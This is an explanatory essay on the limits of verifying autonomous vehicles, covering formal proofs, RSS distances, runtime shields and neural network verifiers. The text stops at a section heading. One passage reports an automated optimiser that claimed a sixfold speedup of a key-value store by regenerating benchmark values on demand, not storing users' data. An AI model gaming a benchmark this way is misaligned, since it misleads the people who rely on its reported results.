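# Why no single technique makes an autonomous system safe, and why passing verification does not guarantee safety

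## What a verification result says, and what safety requires

An autonomous system is a machine that decides for itself how to reach its goals, with little human intervention, in surroundings that nobody can fully predict. Examples include driverless cars, inspection drones and some household robots. Because these machines can hurt people, engineers check them before release and often while they are in service. They prove theorems about a mathematical description of the machine, run simulations, test the machine on a track, monitor it with software as it works, and collect records from the field. Passing any of these checks establishes something only about a particular description or set of trials, and engineers need a further argument to show that the result holds for the machine in everyday use.

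*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), the consensus of a working group of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, describes an autonomous system as one that people tell what to achieve and that works out how. The group classes a robot arm on an assembly line as automation, because its owners control its surroundings so strictly that they can predict every decision it makes. Autonomy also comes in degrees. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) adapts the scale that SAE International, a standards body, publishes for road vehicles. Near the top of the adapted scale is "high autonomy", where the system performs all its planned functions under certain circumstances, such as within one district, and the operator can safely leave it alone.

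Take a car of that kind, driving towards a pedestrian crossing as a woman steps off the kerb.

### The vocabulary, at the crossing

Verification means checking whether a system, or a model of it, meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking whether those requirements, and the finished system, meet the real need, including safety. Leahy and colleagues give a requirement that fits the crossing: on seeing a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away. Verification would show that the car does this. But a car that never recognises people in wheelchairs as pedestrians also meets the requirement, because it only has to stop once it sees a pedestrian, and finding that problem is part of validation.

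A specification is a requirement stated precisely enough for a person or a program to check. Some parts of the car are hard to specify this way. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) asked what the specification would be for the module that tells humans from other objects. They concluded that engineers may do better to specify the whole car instead, by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from any object while moving. This requirement is easy to write mathematically and mentions no learned component. But the car still has to measure the distance with its sensors, so anyone verifying the requirement has to assume that the car recognises objects correctly, which is the part that was hard to specify.

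A model is a simplified description of the system and its surroundings. For the crossing, it might include the car's position, speed and braking strength and the woman's walking speed, but omit the glare on the camera lens. The operational design domain is the conditions in which the makers designed the car to work, such as on particular streets, below a certain speed, in daylight and without snow. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) observe in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report from a workshop of specialists, that many deployed systems are reliable only within such limits. They consider the limits a sensible engineering choice in many cases, and often what makes deployment possible.

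### The conditional form of every positive result

Seshia and colleagues describe formal verification, meaning mathematical proof or exhaustive search by computer, as taking three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to check. The tool returns yes or no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, a sequence of events that violates the property. A yes means that if the model M is faithful and the assumptions A hold, then the property P holds.

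As an illustration, suppose the car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. It takes half a second to start braking after it detects someone, and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. It therefore travels 6.9 metres before braking and 13.8 metres while braking, or 20.7 metres in all. If it detects the woman at least 25 metres ahead, it stops more than 4 metres short of her, which satisfies the ten-foot rule. The braking strength is part of M, the detection distance is part of A, and the ten-foot rule is part of P. If rain means the car slows by only 4 metres per second every second, it needs 31 metres to stop. The theorem is still true, but the car hits the woman if it detects her 25 metres ahead.

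Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the same conditional as a formula:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies". On the left, m is the model, x is the material engineers used to design and check it, such as training data and calibration logs, and Ĝ is the guarantee as proved about them. On the right, w is the real machine, e is the conditions it meets, and G is the guarantee about the world. The letter u stands for m, x, w and e together, because an assumption typically links the two sides, such as the assumption that camera data in service follows the same statistical pattern as the training data. A proof establishes only the first bracket, that m and x satisfy Ĝ.

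The same step appears in robots that reason about what they believe. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes a robot searching a grid for a person. Exhaustive search of its decision program shows that the robot either comes to believe it sees the person or visits every square. To conclude that it actually finds the person, we must also assume that its sensors detect people accurately and its motors carry out its commands. For the car, a proof about the decision software shows that it brakes whenever it believes someone is crossing, but the woman's safety depends on that belief being true.

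Li and colleagues extracted 423 such assumptions stated in 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 on control, verification and checking during operation. Of the labels they gave the assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, although safety was the most common guarantee. These figures are a rough guide, because they count only stated assumptions in a hand-picked set of papers, and some perception assumptions are unlabelled parts of larger models. Still, the pattern is a concern for anyone relying on a safety proof, because detection is the weakest part of the crossing example. One proof in the survey does depend on a sensing assumption that an engineer can test. It holds only if, in every run of a given number of measurements, no more than a stated number go missing.

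### Six premises between "passed" and "safe"

To get from a positive result to "the deployed system is safe", someone has to defend all of the following.

1. P captures the harm to be avoided.
2. M matches the machine.
3. A holds wherever the machine operates.
4. The checking tool is sound, meaning that it never reports a pass when the model can break P.
5. What runs is what the engineers checked.
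6. Nothing relevant has changed since the check.

Whether P captures the harm depends on what people need, and requirements tend to leave things out. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated optimiser that was given the task of speeding up a key-value store, a simple database that saves values and returns them. The optimiser reported a sixfold gain by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values on demand instead of storing them. Nobody had thought to specify that the store must keep its users' data. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a vehicle safety target of fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight motorway driving. Engineers have to break this target down into requirements on sensors, actuators and control software, and each step of the breakdown needs its own check. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist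 quoted by the blogger egdaylight, holds that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. If she is right, most of the danger comes from the requirements, and no proof tool checks whether those are safe.

Computer scientists have worried for decades about whether M matches the machine. In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Smith (1985) argued that correctness proofs for computer systems should not make people feel safer. As Ladkin reports the argument, designers first form a model of the problem and then write a program in its terms, and verification does not check how the model relates to the world. Krentsel and colleagues add that enlarging the model does not solve this problem, because the same question arises about the larger model. In the crossing example, one can add rain, worn tyres and leaves on the road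 to M, but no calculation inside M will show that the list is complete.

Assumptions about a system's surroundings are hard to write down. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could name every relevant variable in rush-hour traffic. A cautious model can include more behaviour than can really occur, but in traffic this would produce so many spurious failures that verification would be useless. They propose choosing assumptions that the car can monitor as it drives, which helps less when its sensors may be unreliable. Control barrier functions, which are mathematical conditions that keep a controller's commands within a safe region, have a similar limitation. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of robots that run large learned models, points out that the guarantees these conditions give are only as reliable as the machine's estimate of its own situation.

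Soundness is the easiest premise to establish. With P, M and A fixed, a proof can cover every case the model allows, provided the proof software is correct. Krentsel and colleagues therefore treat the soundness gap as one that engineers can close in principle. A set of tests is not sound in this sense, because a case nobody ran may fail.

The software that runs may also differ from the software that passed verification. seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to the hardware), has a machine-checked proof. Its *What the Proofs Assume* lists hand-written assembly code, management of the processor's caches and about 1,200 lines of start-up code as things the proof assumes are correct. An automatic tool does check the compiler's output against the source if the compiler uses moderate optimisation, according to the seL4 project. The research group Trustworthy Systems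 adds that the hardware must work to specification, be free from tampering and stay within its operating conditions. A similar list for a car would also include its cameras, radar and brakes, which come from several suppliers.

A verification result can also stop holding when the system or its surroundings change. Krentsel and colleagues describe a program that runs correctly on a graphics processor until a driver update leaves it too little memory. In the same way, the crossing may gain a tram stop, and the car will certainly get new software. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) therefore requires developers to maintain justified confidence through deployment and every later modification, whereas older practice concentrated on the design stage.

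For some systems, one can defend all or nearly all of the list. Krentsel and colleagues cite an adder for 8-bit numbers, which only has to output the sum modulo 256. It has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and P and M can both be exact. Even there, the certainty covers only that property and does not extend to how the circuit behaves when it overheats.

### Uncertainty and context

Leahy and colleagues name two difficulties that separate the car from the adder. One is uncertainty, which is mainly a lack of knowledge, the "unknown unknowns" that nobody anticipated at the design stage. It grows when owners use a system in a setting its designers didn't have in mind, when the setting changes, and when the system itself changes the setting. Pedestrians who learn that driverless cars always yield may start stepping out sooner, and a model of pedestrians built from older footage would then be wrong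 because the cars had changed how pedestrians behave. This kind of uncertainty affects M and A.

Context mostly affects P. Developers used to settle legal, ethical and social requirements at design time, outside verification. Once the machine makes the decisions, whether it meets those requirements depends on what it decides in each situation, so developers have to translate them into checkable behaviour. Suppose the woman at the kerb waves the car through. Stopping is still lawful, but it may confuse her and the driver behind, and it is unclear what the specification should require. Context also complicates M, because the car bases its decisions on its own simplified picture of the scene. The working group reports that it is unclear how to verify that such a picture is correct.

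### Realism against coverage

Using more than one method is worthwhile mainly because different methods leave different premises open. They differ because of a trade-off between realism and coverage, the share of possible situations that a method examines. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) describes this trade-off.

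A model checker, the program that carries out exhaustive search, visits every state that a model can reach. To make this feasible, engineers usually reduce the world to a finite number of states. For example, the woman is on the crossing or off it, and the car is far, near or stopped. A simulator can include momentum, friction and sensor noise, and it can run the car's real control code, but it only samples the possible situations. Physical experiments have real brakes and real weather, but they are slow and expensive, and no ethics board would approve driving a car at a volunteer repeatedly. In Webster and colleagues' study of a robot handing an object to a person, the formal models had between about 15,600 and 43,000 states. No single check took longer than 51 seconds, while one simulated handover took 69 seconds.

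The form of P also varies with the technique. A model checker needs a logical formula, which is precise but narrow. Simulators use assertions, short pieces of code that test a condition during the run. These can refer to physical quantities that the formula leaves out. Experimenters can work from ordinary text, so they can ask whether the pedestrian felt safe. Farrell and colleagues ask whether different techniques applied to one system verify the same property.

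Webster and colleagues conclude from the trade-off that for robot assistants "no single technique is adequate to cover the whole system in practice". The University of Bristol's *Verification & Validation* page makes much the same claim about complex systems generally, but several of the paper's authors worked there, so it is hardly independent support. The limit is a practical one, because each detail added to a formal model multiplies the states to search, until the checker runs out of memory or time. A small enough system, such as the adder, avoids this problem, but a car in traffic does not, so its engineers have to choose among methods that each leave some premises for other evidence to support.

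| Method | What it examines | What a pass shows | Premises it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification of a model | Every state of an abstract model of car and crossing | The model never breaks P | P captures the harm; M matches the machine; A holds in service |
| Formal verification of a neural network | A trained network, over a defined set of inputs | The output stays within stated bounds for every input in the set | The bounds capture the harm; real camera images fall within the set |
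| Simulation | A sample of runs in a detailed model, often with the real control code | No failure in the runs tried | The untried runs are safe too; the simulator matches car and street |
| Hardware-in-the-loop testing | Real components connected to a simulated remainder | Those components worked in the runs tried | The untried runs are safe too; the simulated remainder is faithful |
| Physical trials | The real machine in a small number of staged situations | It behaved acceptably in those situations | The untried situations are safe too; public roads resemble the test site |
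| Runtime monitor | The current journey, as the sensors report it | The monitor has detected no breach of its rules so far | The rules capture the harm; the sensors are right; a safe action remains when an alarm comes |
| Field data | The machine in service over a recorded period | How often recorded harm occurred in that period | The records are complete; software, roads and use stay the same |

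## Proofs about a model of the vehicle and its surroundings

Engineers prove properties of a vehicle model in two main ways. A model checker checks the model's states one by one. A theorem prover helps a person write a proof that covers all the states at once, which matters for vehicles because position and speed vary continuously.

### From a model to a proof or a counterexample

Model checking works best on the discrete decisions inside a car. The engineer writes the model as a finite-state machine, a list of states and the permitted steps between them. The engineer then writes the property in a temporal logic, a notation for claims such as "the car never enters the crossing while someone is on it". The checker starts from the initial states and follows every permitted step until it finds no new states. If it reaches a state that breaks the property, the steps that led there form a counterexample.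 *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) describes how researchers turned the UK Civil Aviation Authority's Rules of the Air into logical properties for a pilotless aircraft. A model checker confirmed that the program making the aircraft's decisions satisfies them.

The number of states is already the main limit on model checking, and continuous motion makes it infinite because a car's position can take infinitely many values. Engineers can compute regions that are certain to contain every position the car could reach, and move those regions forward in time, instead of rounding positions into coarse steps. These analyses often cover only a limited period, but a theorem prover can handle infinitely many states and journeys of any length.

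Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, show how this works on a deliberately crude car. The car is at position p on a line, and it must never reach zero, so the property is p > 0. A controller sets the velocity v, which takes effect at once, and the controller runs at least once every T seconds. The model is a loop with two parts:

- Control: pick any velocity v for which p + Tv > 0.
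- Motion: let p change at the rate v for at most T seconds.

Engineers call such a mixture of discrete decisions and continuous motion a hybrid system. KeYmaera X, the theorem prover in the paper's title, works with a logic for hybrid systems called differential dynamic logic, in which the claim looks like this:

T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(control; motion)*] p > 0

The sign ∧ means "and", the star means "repeated any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run of". The formula means that if the car's position is positive at the start, it is positive after any number of passes through the loop.

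Nobody can try every run, so the proof needs a loop invariant, a condition that one pass through the loop cannot break. The engineer has to prove that the invariant holds at the start, that one pass preserves it, and that it implies the property. For the crude car the invariant is p > 0, the property itself, so only the second of these takes work. During one pass the car moves in a straight line from p towards p + Tv. Both ends are positive, so every point between them is positive, and the proof covers journeys of any length.

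With T at half a second and the car 10 metres from zero, the controller may choose any approach speed below 20 metres per second. If the controller sometimes takes 0.6 seconds to run again, a car approaching at 19 metres per second can end up 1.4 metres on the wrong side of zero, so an engineer who puts the longer delay into the motion part can no longer complete the proof. A failed proof is harder to interpret than a model checker's counterexample, because the property may be false or the engineer may have picked a poor invariant. Luckcuck also warns that theorem proving takes longer to learn than other formal techniques, and that its results are harder to explain to people who don't know the mathematics.

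### The safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017 for automated cars. Its rule for following another car in the same lane comes from imagining the worst case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. For the whole of its response time the rear car does the worst possible thing and accelerates at full power. It then brakes, but only as hard as its makers can guarantee. The safe distance d is the smallest gap at which the rear car still stops without hitting the front one:

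d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

If the result is negative, d is zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | Speed of the rear car | 30 m/s |
| v₂ | Speed of the front car | 30 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | Greatest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 3 m/s² |
| b₁ | Braking that the rear car can always achieve | 6 m/s² |
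| b₂ | Hardest braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, 15 + 0.4 metres. By then it is travelling at 31.5 metres per second and needs another 82.7 metres to stop. The front car moves 56.3 metres while stopping, which is subtracted from the rear car's total. The safe distance is therefore about 41.8 metres, or 1.4 seconds at the rear car's initial speed.

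*Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) proves in KeYmaera X that cars following this rule do not collide, meaning that the rear car's position x₁ never passes the front car's position x₂. (The paper prints the rule's second term without ρ², which must be a slip, because ½a alone is not a distance.) The model has the same loop structure as the crude car. When the gap is at least d, both cars may accelerate or brake freely within their limits. When the gap is smaller, the rear car must brake at b₁ or harder, while the front car may still do anything up to braking at b₂. Only the rear car has to react, because under RSS the follower is responsible for not hitting the car ahead.

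The invariant adds a condition on where the cars would come to rest:

x₁ + v₁² / (2b₁) ≤ x₂ + v₂² / (2b₂)

The left side is the point where the rear car would stop if it started braking at b₁ now, and the right side is where the front car would stop if it started braking at b₂ now. A gap of at least d guarantees that this condition still holds after ρ seconds of the worst behaviour. Once the rear car is braking at b₁ or harder, its stopping point no longer moves forward, and the front car's stopping point never moves back. The condition therefore holds after every pass through the loop.

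Strauss and Mitsch also proved that if the cars start with a gap even slightly below d, the model contains a run that ends in a collision. They proved the corresponding results for two cars driving towards each other in one lane, where both must brake. With the numbers in the table, the gap in that case must be about 196 metres.

If the rear car has worn tyres and can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the safe distance becomes 83.2 metres. If the car keeps to 41.8 metres and the worst case happens, it hits the stationary car in front at about 18 metres per second, or 65 km/h. As with the wet road at the crossing, the proof for 41.8 metres remains valid, because it assumes braking at 6, which this car cannot achieve. The theorem holds for every positive b₁ below b₂, so it gives the right distance when b₁ is set to 4. The error is in the value chosen for b₁, which has to come from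 brake tests, tyre inspections and knowledge of the road surface.

One could enter 4 from the start and keep 83 metres at all times, but on a busy motorway other drivers would probably keep pulling into that 2.8-second gap. One could also include tyre friction in the model. Strauss and Mitsch left it out because, with friction included, the equations of motion have no solution that can be written as a formula, so the proof would need more advanced methods. Someone would still have to measure the friction.

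The step from proof to running software also depends on a premise of this sort. Strauss and Mitsch proved that a particular driving rule stays within the limits of the general one, and they gave a translation into Python that preserves safety. To keep the translation proof simple, they treated the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers. They say that interval arithmetic, a known technique, could deal with the difference.

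The limit on the front car's deceleration matters as much as the tyres. A front car that hits a stationary lorry decelerates at much more than 8 metres per second squared. If it stopped instantly, the follower would need 98 metres, and the theorem does not cover this case. This exclusion is at least visible in the definition of b₂.

### Faulty controllers that pass

People can also exclude cases from a model without noticing. In *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe*, Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2024) model an automated car that must stop for obstacles in its lane. Any such model needs an assumption about where obstacles can be, since no controller can avoid one that appears a metre in front of a fast car. The researchers therefore make the seemingly harmless assumption that an obstacle is never closer than the car's braking distance, v² / (2b) for speed v and ordinary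 braking b.

In each pass through the loop, the model first places an obstacle somewhere that the assumption permits. The ordinary driving software then requests an acceleration, and a safety controller either passes the request on or replaces it with hard braking. Finally, the car moves for at most T seconds. The safety controller is faulty because it checks only that the car would not reach the obstacle within the next T seconds at full acceleration, not whether the car could still stop afterwards.

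Suppose T is 1 second, braking b is 3 metres per second squared, and full acceleration is 2 metres per second squared. The car is standing still, 1 metre from an obstacle, when the driving software requests an acceleration of 1.8. At full acceleration the car would cover exactly 1 metre in the next second, so the safety controller passes the request on. A second later the car has moved 0.9 metres and is travelling at 1.8 metres per second. Braking at b, it needs 0.54 metres to stop, but the obstacle is 0.1 metres away. To avoid hitting it, the car would have to brake at more than 16 metres per second squared, far more than an ordinary car can manage.

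KeYmaera X nevertheless accepts a proof that this car never hits anything. On the next pass, the model places the obstacle again, and the assumption again requires it to be at least one braking distance away. If the obstacle stays where it was, it violates the assumption, so the logic discards that run. In every run the proof covers, the obstacle has therefore jumped to at least 1.44 metres from the starting point. The proof is correct, but only for a world where obstacles get out of the way. Selvaraj and colleagues call this an exploiting controller, because the modelled surroundings have to change to accommodate its bad decisions.

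They describe a related error, the unchallenged controller. Suppose the engineer also assumes that the driving software never requests an acceleration that would take the car further in T seconds than its braking distance. This assumption and the one about obstacles rule out a collision by themselves. The proof then succeeds whatever the safety controller does, so it establishes nothing about the controller. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other, so the model has no possible runs and every safety property is trivially true.

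The engineer can fix this by proving two extra statements alongside the safety property. To rule out exploiting controllers, the engineer lists the movements that obstacles must always be free to make, such as staying still, and proves that the assumptions permit them in every state that satisfies the invariant. The faulty model fails this check because its proof used the weak invariant "the car has not passed the obstacle". That invariant is true when the car is 0.1 metres away and moving at 1.8 metres per second, but in that state the assumption does not allow the obstacle to stay still. The stronger invariant "the car can still stop before the obstacle" passes the check, but the faulty controller does not preserve it, so the engineer can no longer prove the car safe.

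To check that a proof tests the controller, the engineer removes the controller from the model and proves that something can then go wrong. If the invariant still holds, the original proof did not test the controller.

Selvaraj and colleagues repaired the controller by adding a check that the car could still stop after a further T seconds of full acceleration. The repaired condition has the same form as the RSS distance when the front car is already stationary. In the example it requires 1.67 metres and only 1 is available, so the controller brakes. The repaired model passed both checks, as did a published model of the European Train Control System, a standard for supervising trains. A simpler precaution, which they call good modelling practice, is to let the surroundings do nothing on any pass. That alone would have exposed the exploiting controller in this example.

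A runtime monitor for violated assumptions would have helped little, because by the time it detected that the obstacle had not moved, the car would already have accelerated towards it. One constructed example and one train model cannot show how common the fault is in published proofs. The checks also depend on the engineer's list of movements, and neither will add an obstacle that rolls towards the car if nobody thinks of it.

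### From the highway proof to a neural network

RSS and the Chalmers example concern controllers that a person can write as a few lines of logic. Many driving systems instead use neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training. Prebet and colleagues connected a proof to such a network in a case study set for the formal methods conference ABZ 2025. The organisers supplied a written specification, a simulator called highway-env, and trained networks that drive a car on a simulated highway.

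The proved model has one straight lane and two cars of length L, with speeds between zero and a maximum V. The other car may change its acceleration at any moment. The controlled car reacts at least every T seconds, and its braking strength may vary but never falls below a guaranteed minimum. When the controlled car is behind, it must avoid hitting the front car if that car brakes, and the safety condition resembles RSS. When it is ahead, the car behind may accelerate into it. To an observer moving at speed V, both cars then travel backwards, so the argument for following applies with the roles adjusted. The only starting positions excluded are those from which no controller could guarantee avoiding a crash. After the researchers supplied the invariant, KeYmaera X checked the main proof for the car-following case in about 15 seconds and 21,000 steps.

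That theorem covers every controller that obeys certain limits on acceleration, but nobody has yet shown that a given network obeys them. ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, closes this gap by turning the proved model into an arithmetic test on the values before and after a decision. For the crude car, the test requires that the controller has left the position p unchanged, reset its clock, and set a velocity v⁺ such that p + Tv⁺ > 0. If p is 10 metres and T is half a second, a velocity of −15 metres per second passes and −25 fails. If a decision passes, the proved controller could have made the same one, so the safety proof applies to it.

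In the highway case, the network chooses among braking, keeping its speed and accelerating. The ModelPlex test for a following car always permits braking, but permits the other two actions only when there is enough room. With the braking and response figures from the RSS example and cars 5 metres long, the cars' positions must be more than 38.8 metres apart for the following car to keep its speed, and more than 46.8 metres apart for it to accelerate. The distance for accelerating is exactly the RSS distance plus one car length.

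Prebet and colleagues used the test in three ways. A monitor checks the network's choice as the car drives and replaces a failing choice with a safe one. A shield instead picks the network's highest-ranked action among those that pass. Before the car drives, a neural network verifier can search the invariant for states where the network's choice would fail the test. If it finds none, the network needs no monitor or shield within the model.

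The network had two layers of 256 units and, according to Prebet and colleagues' slides, did not crash in 1,000 runs of the standard simulator. After 3.6 hours, the verifier returned 14,917 regions of states in which the network chose an unsafe action. When the researchers started simulations from examples in these regions, they recorded 538 crashes in the standard simulator, all of which braking would have prevented. They recorded 3,593 crashes when the front car made an emergency stop.

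The network then ran, with and without protection, from 1,000 starting states inside the invariant. In the emergency-braking runs, the controlled car also had only its guaranteed minimum braking. The reward is the score the network is trained to maximise.

| Behaviour of the front car | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard simulator | 0% crashes, reward 17.63 | 0% crashes, reward 16.72 | 0% crashes, reward 17.63 |
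| Emergency braking | 99.6% crashes, reward 5.44 | 0% crashes, reward 16.47 | 0% crashes, reward 16.47 |

This is good evidence for using proofs alongside simulation. A thousand clean simulation runs had not revealed that the network would crash almost every time the car ahead braked hard. The shield prevented those crashes without reducing reward under standard conditions, while the monitor reduced it by about 5%.

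Prebet and colleagues also trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 units, on harder situations in which the front car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop in each control round. This network had no crashes in 1,000 emergency-braking runs, but the verifier still returned 11,059 unsafe regions. Simulations started in those regions produced 4,852 crashes in the standard simulator and 8,713 with emergency braking. The smaller network was not necessarily worse than the earlier one, because its verification covered up to five cars instead of two.

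To extend the check to five cars, the researchers assumed that each car ahead of the controlled one is slower than the car in front of it, so the cars ahead can avoid hitting one another. Like b₂ in the RSS proof, this assumption excludes the case where a front car stops abruptly because it has hit something.

### When the model and the simulator disagree

The theorem did not apply to the networks that came with the case study. The specification defines braking as slowing the car, but in the supplied configuration, "brake" lowered a target speed, and a separate controller then adjusted the car's speed towards that target. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would speed up after a "brake" command, because the target would only drop to 15. Similarly, "faster" could slow the car down. Prebet and colleagues had to change the configuration and train new networks before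 they could verify anything.

Other differences affected what the networks learned. The simulated traffic follows a formula designed for studying congestion, and its cars rarely brake hard. The simulator always gives the controlled car full braking power, although the specification allows less. It also seems to start runs from a small part of the permitted range. A network trained in this simulator has little chance to learn about emergency stops, which fits the 99.6% crash rate.

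The controlled car braked as hard as it could but still crashed 181 times in the standard simulator and 40 times with emergency braking. According to the theorem, these crashes were impossible. They happened because the simulator advances the cars in small jumps and holds the speed constant within each jump, whereas the proof treats motion as continuous. For a car braking from 30 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared, ten jumps per second overstate the stopping distance by 1.5 metres if each jump uses the speed at its start. With a hundred jumps per second, the error falls to 15 centimetres. When the researchers used smaller jumps, these crashes disappeared, but nearly all the crashes that the network had caused remained.

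Prebet and colleagues conclude that highway-env, as supplied, is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers. They acknowledge that they always treated the model as right and the simulator as wrong. They could justify this with the written specification, but other projects may not have one, and an engineer might then reasonably change the model instead. The study did not require either the specification or the simulator to match a real car.

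The disagreement also weakens the claims one can make for the shield. Such a shield normally checks decisions only while the surroundings behave as the model predicts. In highway-env, that condition would have switched the shield off in most situations, so the researchers relaxed it and checked only whether the current state satisfied the invariant. They also had to widen the permitted speeds, because the simulator sometimes produced values below zero or above the maximum. The monitor ran as ordinary Python code, without the proved translation that normally comes with the method. The absence of crashes in these runs is therefore partly a simulation result and does not follow from the theorem alone.

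## Proofs about neural networks

Prebet and colleagues used a neural network verifier to find the highway states in which their network chose an unsafe action. Such a verifier takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that every input in the set produces an output that meets the condition. Testing the inputs one at a time would never finish, so the verifier calculates limits on the output for the whole set at once.

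### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Its hidden layer has two neurons. Each neuron subtracts one input from the other and applies ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output y is the sum of the two results:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

The inputs could be scaled readings from two speed sensors, in which case y is the difference between them. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. This holds because two numbers between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1, but the verifier has to derive it from the network's weights.

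The simplest method is to propagate intervals. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1 after ReLU, and y lies between 0 and 2. This proves that y never exceeds 2.5. For a limit of 1.5, the verifier returns "unknown", because its bound is too high and it has no counterexample. The bound is loose because the calculation allows h₁ and h₂ to equal 1 at the same time, although one is always zero when the other is positive.

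One remedy is to split the inputs. If x₁ is at most 0.5, then h₁ is at most 0.5 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is at most 1.5. If x₁ is at least 0.5, the limits on h₁ and h₂ swap, and y is again at most 1.5. The property holds on both halves, so it holds everywhere. Engineers call this method branch and bound. The verifier keeps dividing the undecided pieces until it can settle each one.

Another remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of plain numbers. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing both neurons by their lines gives

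y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and the property follows without any splitting.

Constraint solving instead uses the fact that each neuron is either on, passing its sum through, or off, giving zero. Once the solver fixes which neurons are on, the network becomes a set of linear equations, and the solver can check whether any input makes y greater than 1.5. The small network has four combinations. With both neurons on or both off, x₁ must equal x₂ and y is 0. With only one on, y is at most 1. The property therefore holds for every combination, which completes the proof. A network with 300 such neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than 10⁹⁰, so a solver has to rule out nearly all of them without checking them individually.

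Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it can prove every true property. Interval propagation on its own is sound but incomplete, as the "unknown" above shows. Complete methods can take exponentially longer as networks grow. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools combine bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. Several tools first search for a counterexample, since finding one makes a proof attempt unnecessary.

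### What to prove about a camera image

At the pedestrian crossing, the natural property to prove is that if the image contains a pedestrian, the network reports one. To state this for a verifier, an engineer would have to define the set of all pixel arrays that show a pedestrian. The woman may be wearing a raincoat, pushing a bicycle or standing half behind a van. A definition that covered all such images correctly would be a perfect pedestrian detector, which nobody has.

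In their guidance for developers of autonomous vehicles, *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, Khlaaf and Ryan conclude that perception systems are poorly suited to constraints that a tool can prove. *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving* (Burgio, Ferrando and Villani, 2024) adds that perception outputs depend on context and come with varying levels of confidence. For instance, a camera system that watches the driver might predict that he will fall asleep in five minutes, but it is hard to say which images would make that prediction correct.

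Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They choose an image x*, allow each pixel to change by at most a small amount ε, and require the network to keep the same label:

if |xᵢ − x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then label(x) = label(x*)

The formula only compares the network's labels before and after the pixels change, so it doesn't need a definition of a pedestrian. However, the original label may be wrong. If the network labels the woman a lamp post, a successful proof establishes that it will still label her a lamp post when the pixels change slightly.

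Researchers can partly fix this by starting from test images people have already labelled. Certified accuracy is the share of those images that the network labels correctly and provably would still label correctly after any allowed change. For one network in Ladner and colleagues' report, which sorts small photographs into ten classes, ordinary accuracy was 83.5%, and certified accuracy was 66.0% when each pixel could change by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. For a network of the same design, trained and checked for changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A different coat would change many pixels by far more than 8 levels.

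Khlaaf and Ryan object that the size of the neighbourhood around each image is arbitrary, and that nobody can list in advance all the images near which the label should stay constant. They find it unclear what assurance, if any, robustness at chosen points gives. Their objection seems right about proofs, but a failed attempt at a proof can still reveal a weakness. The 2026 competition included 45 robustness properties for three networks that read German traffic signs. No tool proved any of these properties, and the most successful one found counterexamples to 36. One of the networks had correctly labelled 96.5% of the German test images, so measuring accuracy had not revealed the weakness. It scored 81.5% on Chinese signs from the classes that the two countries share, and robustness around a German image would not have predicted that drop.

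Researchers can also vary a camera's position or angle instead of pixel brightness. Another set of competition problems does this with an indoor camera, and the leading tools proved 93 of its 100 properties. But the movements are tiny, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees, and a car's camera will shake by more than that on any road.

### Aircraft encounters as numbers

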